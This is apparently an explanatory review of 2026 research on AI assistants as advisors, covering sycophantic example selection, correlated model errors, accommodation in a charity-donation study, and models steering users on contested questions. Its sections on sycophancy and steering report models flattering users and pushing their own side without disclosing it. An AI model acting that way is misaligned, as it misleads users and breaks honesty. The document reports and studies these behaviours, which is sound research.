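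The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. When one of the two judging models scored the instructional replies alone, its scores were 6 to 34 points higher than the other's, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order.

A Pander Score near zero is ideal only when the user's opinion adds no information, so Botas and colleagues chose statements on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. They also warn that a model with rigid beliefs could score well while ignoring new evidence. A model that rejected textbook corrections as often as Opus 5 did could have an excellent Pander Score, so a developer would also need to test how it responds to good corrections.

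## Where the comparison with a human advisor fails

The judge-advisor design assumes that the advisor forms an opinion separately, reports it honestly and has some reason to get it right. These assumptions sometimes fail between people too, but they fail differently when one party is an AI.

### What carries over

A judge should give more weight to sources with better records, but only some models do. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models contradictory reports from two sources, along with each source's track record, and then swapped the records. The swap changed the share of choices backing a given source by 100 percentage points in GPT-6 Sol, 88 in Kimi-K2.6, 33 in Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 in GPT-5.4. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. Two other Qwen models relied much more on track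 records once the prompt included a principle for weighing evidence, so the problem is partly fixable.

The models differed just as much in how they treated reports that all came from one original observation. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the evidence was independent, while GPT-6 Sol's shifted by less than one. GPT-6 Sol may have responded so little because the track records already determined most of its choices.

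A model sometimes adjusts to advice in the way Bayes' rule requires but gives the source the wrong weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three small reasoning models that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a particular answer. On average, a given source's suggestion raised that answer's log-odds by roughly the same amount however likely the answer had seemed before, as Bayes' rule requires. The professor had the most influence, and the friend had almost the same influence as the dog.

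Two of these models also moved towards a predictor's suggestion when the prompt said the predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than chance. They did so even when the prompt said the predictor was never right, which would be a good reason to pick a different option. People also give weight to random numbers, so the models resemble human judges fairly well in this respect.

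### An advisor that already knows the judge's view

An assistant that has heard the user's opinion can mislead even a perfectly rational user without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this happens when the assistant picks examples to fit what the user already believes and the user takes them for a fair sample.

Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind some number sequences. They think "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. If a chatbot offers 8-10-12 and the user treats it as a random example of the true rule, their confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 91%. A second such example takes it to 99%. But a chatbot that fits its examples to the user's guess would have offered the same sequences under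 either rule, so the examples give the user no evidence about which rule is correct.

The average opinion doesn't show the damage, because individual users become surer of their guesses while the group gets no closer to the truth. Suppose half of users guess the narrow rule, half guess the broad one, and each sees a single example drawn from the rule they guessed. The first group ends up 91% confident in the narrow rule and the second group 9% confident in it on average, so the overall average is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general if users guess each rule as often as they think it is true.

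In one experiment, 557 people worked with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 to try to discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence out of 100. They then saw two more sequences and guessed again after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
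| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those who used the one told to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because 16% of the random-sequence group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

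The experiment had no human advisors, and a friend might have done no better, since people looking for a rule tend to test examples that fit their own guess. But it does show that checking an advisor's accuracy isn't enough. The sequences chosen to fit people's guesses also satisfied the true rule, so a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with them. Asking an advisor for examples before sharing a guess would be a better safeguard.

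### Several assistants, few independent opinions

A user who distrusts one assistant can ask others, but a second opinion is less useful when assistants make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. People would also share some wrong answers, because some are more tempting than others.

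In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether the first implied the second. Their errors were so strongly correlated that the nine were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent models, depending on the dataset. On the main dataset, adding more similar models could not have raised this above about 2.6. As a rough comparison, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. This comparison favours people because the majority view of 100 people determined which answers counted as right.

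All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset and were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The people who deferred to unanimous panels in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment may have been assuming an error rate closer to 0.02%.

Choosing assistants from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accepted the same false claim, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that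 both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly.

Accuracy often matters more than whether two models come from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A user looking for a second assistant should probably pick the most accurate one available, whoever makes it.

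Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, they share at least one error. But models that accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent and pass the check, so passing is only weak reassurance.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. This is 5.2%, more than twice the rate implied by the correlations between pairs. The answer key could be wrong on a few of these problems, but on the rest, no method of choosing between the models' answers could have helped.

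Even when one of the models is right, it is hard to tell which. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect method of choosing a model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing, and they achieved little or none of that gain.

Agreement between several assistants therefore deserves about as much weight as one or two opinions. Disagreement is a warning that the majority may be wrong. In Kohli's panel, the majority was right on 91% of unanimous items but only 63% of the others. A measurement, or a colleague who hasn't consulted a chatbot, would add more information than another assistant. But two colleagues who asked the same chatbot can seem independent when they are mostly repeating its answer.

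### Resemblance by accommodation

Human advisors often agree with the people they advise because the two are similar. A model can reach the same agreement by adapting to the user. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the split in a live chat, either with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or with another participant, and others had no discussion.

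Human advisors who named an amount suggested donating £35.90 on average, and the model suggested £36.70. But when the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, whether they addressed it as a donor or as an advisor. The human advisors came from the same pool as the people they advised, so their suggestions were evidence of what similar people consider reasonable. The model seems to have arrived at a similar figure by accommodating the person in the chat, so its suggestions did not provide that evidence. A researcher who tested the model only with single questions would have badly misjudged the advice it gave in conversation.

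Neither kind of advice detectably changed how much people gave. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a real effect of a few pounds. Most people seem to have made up their minds beforehand, since the amount they named before the chat strongly predicted their final donation. Advice might matter more to people who are less sure what they want.

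### Steering without saying so

Models can also push users towards a side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this on 220 questions with no agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI. They first made each model pick a side. In new conversations, they presented each model with a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking the question through. Two other language models scored how strongly each reply backed either side.

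When asked to argue for a particular side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, regardless of which side they had picked themselves. They differed much more when the user wanted help. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok 4.6 moved towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

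The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned away from the side the model had picked, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never presented a view as its own. Sonnet 5 presented a view as its own in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok in only 1%.

The 85% figure probably overstates how much the models concealed. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, and most users would take a verdict as the assistant's opinion whether or not it began with "I think". Muse is a clearer case of concealment. It took a strong side on 73% of the policy questions when it had to choose, but didn't state a view of its own in any of 282 policy replies.

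A model's own side seems to have shaped its advice. Altering the internal activity associated with that side reversed the advice in two of the three models that the researchers could test this way. However, a forced choice isn't necessarily a settled position, and a reply may criticise the user's view because the arguments against it are good.

Human advisors also keep opinions to themselves, and Pradhan and colleagues had no human comparison group. In the donation study, the model stated its own preference more often than the human advisors did. Scale may be the more important difference, because one company's assistant can nudge millions of users in the same direction.

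A user can check for accommodation and steering by asking the same question in two new conversations and favoring a different answer in each. If the recommendation flips, the assistant is following the user. If it stays the same, it could rest on good reasons or on the model's own leaning.

### Why the usual signs of a good advisor mislead

People judge human advisors partly by signs of effort. Someone who writes several hundred words of careful reasoning has probably thought about the problem, but a model can produce the same text in seconds. In the donation study, the model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisors wrote 65. People rated the model considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

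The model's agreeableness may have helped too. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged it. People who found their advisor more agreeable, whether human or AI, also rated it as less manipulative. An assistant that avoids disagreement may therefore seem more honest than one that corrects its users.

Ratings don't reliably show how much advice influences people. The model got better ratings, but this didn't lead to different donations. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much. Companies that want to know whether people over-rely on an assistant need to measure what people do with its advice.

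Confidence is useful only if it rises and falls with accuracy. A human advisor who is always certain and often wrong gets a reputation for it among colleagues. The confidence reported by the AIs in the trivia tournament was barely better than chance at showing who was right in a disagreement, and a new user can't tell this from a confident reply. Reputation also depends on the advisor staying the same, but companies regularly replace the model behind an assistant, so its past record may be a poor guide.

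A human advisor also has more to lose from bad advice. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable in a way an algorithm can't. The company that provides the algorithm may still be liable, but it seldom knows about a particular reply. On questions with no correct answer, nobody can point to an error, which is why Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position shapes their advice. Accountability gives the judge some idea of the advisor's interests, but it doesn't guarantee good advice. A doctor who fears a lawsuit, for example, may recommend tests the patient doesn't need.

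### Human advisors who expect a chatbot

AI can also change the advice that people give. Liu and Sinchaisri model an advisor who wants someone's final estimate to land on a target, which could be the truth or something that suits the advisor. The advisor can predict what the person's AI assistant will recommend, but not whether the person will consult it. In this model, the advisor should exaggerate in the opposite direction from the AI.

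Suppose the advisor correctly expects 400 grant applications, and the person's initial estimate is also 400. The person's AI would say 300, and the person averages all the estimates they have. If they always ask the AI, the advisor should say 500, because the average of 400, 500 and 300 is 400. If they never ask it, the advisor should say 400.

If the person asks the AI half the time, no single recommendation produces an accurate final estimate in both cases. A recommendation of about 431 has the lowest expected squared error, leading to a final estimate of 377 when the person asks the AI and 415 when they don't. An honest recommendation of 400 leads to 367 and 400. Exaggeration therefore reduces the expected squared error from 556 to 385, but it misleads the person whenever they rely on the advisor alone.

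The general formula for the best recommendation is

recommendation = target + correction for the person's initial estimate + k × (target − AI's recommendation)

where k measures how strongly the advisor should counteract the AI. In the example, k is 0 if the person never asks the AI, 0.31 if they ask half the time and 1 if they always do. The correction is zero here because the initial estimate is already on target. If it had been 300, the advisor would have added another 100 to offset it, which would be a reason to exaggerate even without a chatbot.

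As people come to trust their AI more, k rises and then falls, because an AI with little influence isn't worth counteracting, while one that dominates the decision leaves the advisor with too little influence to counteract it. The advisor does worse if the person thinks the AI knows relevant personal details that the advisor doesn't, because the person then gives the AI relatively more weight.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tested exaggerated advice in their forecasting game. They set the city AI's recommendation as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the other side. People's final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average with this advice and by 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5, so the benefit could be due to chance. Constructing this advice required knowing the right answer, which a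 real advisor doesn't know. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to exaggerated advice, but not whether human advisors would give it.

The model assumes that people take the advice at face value. Someone who suspected exaggeration would correct for it, and the advisor might then exaggerate more. A person who asks both a professional and a chatbot could avoid this by telling the professional what the chatbot said, so the professional could respond to it openly.

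### When the user advises the model

A user who gives a model advice is usually the person the model works for. In standard experiments, such as those in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, the advisor's view is only evidence. A user's view can also be a preference or an instruction, and the same words can express any of these.

A user might write "I'd go with 400" about the number of applications to a grant programme. If they want a forecast, the assistant should treat the number as evidence. If its own estimate is 300, and the two estimates are independent and equally accurate, it should answer 350. It should also mention the 300, or the user may average 350 with 400 and count their own guess twice. But if the user wants a budget based on 400 applications, the number is an instruction, so the assistant should use it and point out that it expects fewer.

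Ranking options by the user's own priorities needs a different approach. Suppose someone wants help ranking three flats and says the commute matters twice as much as the rent. The table shows each flat's score out of ten for both.

| Flat | Commute | Rent | Total with the user's priorities | Total with equal priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 18 | 13 |
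| C | 6 | 5 | 17 | 11 |

Flat A ranks first under the user's priorities. An assistant that gave the commute and the rent equal importance would rank B first, but compromising between the two sets of priorities would be wrong because they aren't estimates of the same fact. The user decides what matters to them, so their stated priorities should get a weight of 1.

The scores themselves are still factual. If the timetable shows that A's commute is much longer than the user thinks and deserves only a 4, A's total falls to 11 and it comes last. The assistant should say so, even if the user strongly prefers A. It could also mention that the user keeps asking about cheap flats despite saying that the commute matters most, but the user should decide what to do about that.

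Batista and Griffiths make a similar distinction, writing that companies train models to align with users' values but also give the models incentives to align with users' views. They add that matching the user's expectations is often right in creative work. An assistant will repeat the user's mistakes if it treats factual beliefs as preferences, and it will replace the user's judgement with its own if it tries to correct preferences as though they were mistaken beliefs.

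In the donation study, how much to give was largely the donor's own choice, so a model that suggested £37 instead of £97 may have been right to accommodate the user. For the same reason, the 87% rate of affirming users' plans isn't an error rate. But going along with a false belief about what the charity does would have been a mistake.

Moral questions are harder to classify. In the tests by Pradhan and colleagues, all six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy. That looks like overreach if the question is only about how the user wants to live. But one dilemma was whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement, and the victims of the fraud also have a stake in the answer. An assistant could reasonably argue against keeping quiet, as long as it does so openly.
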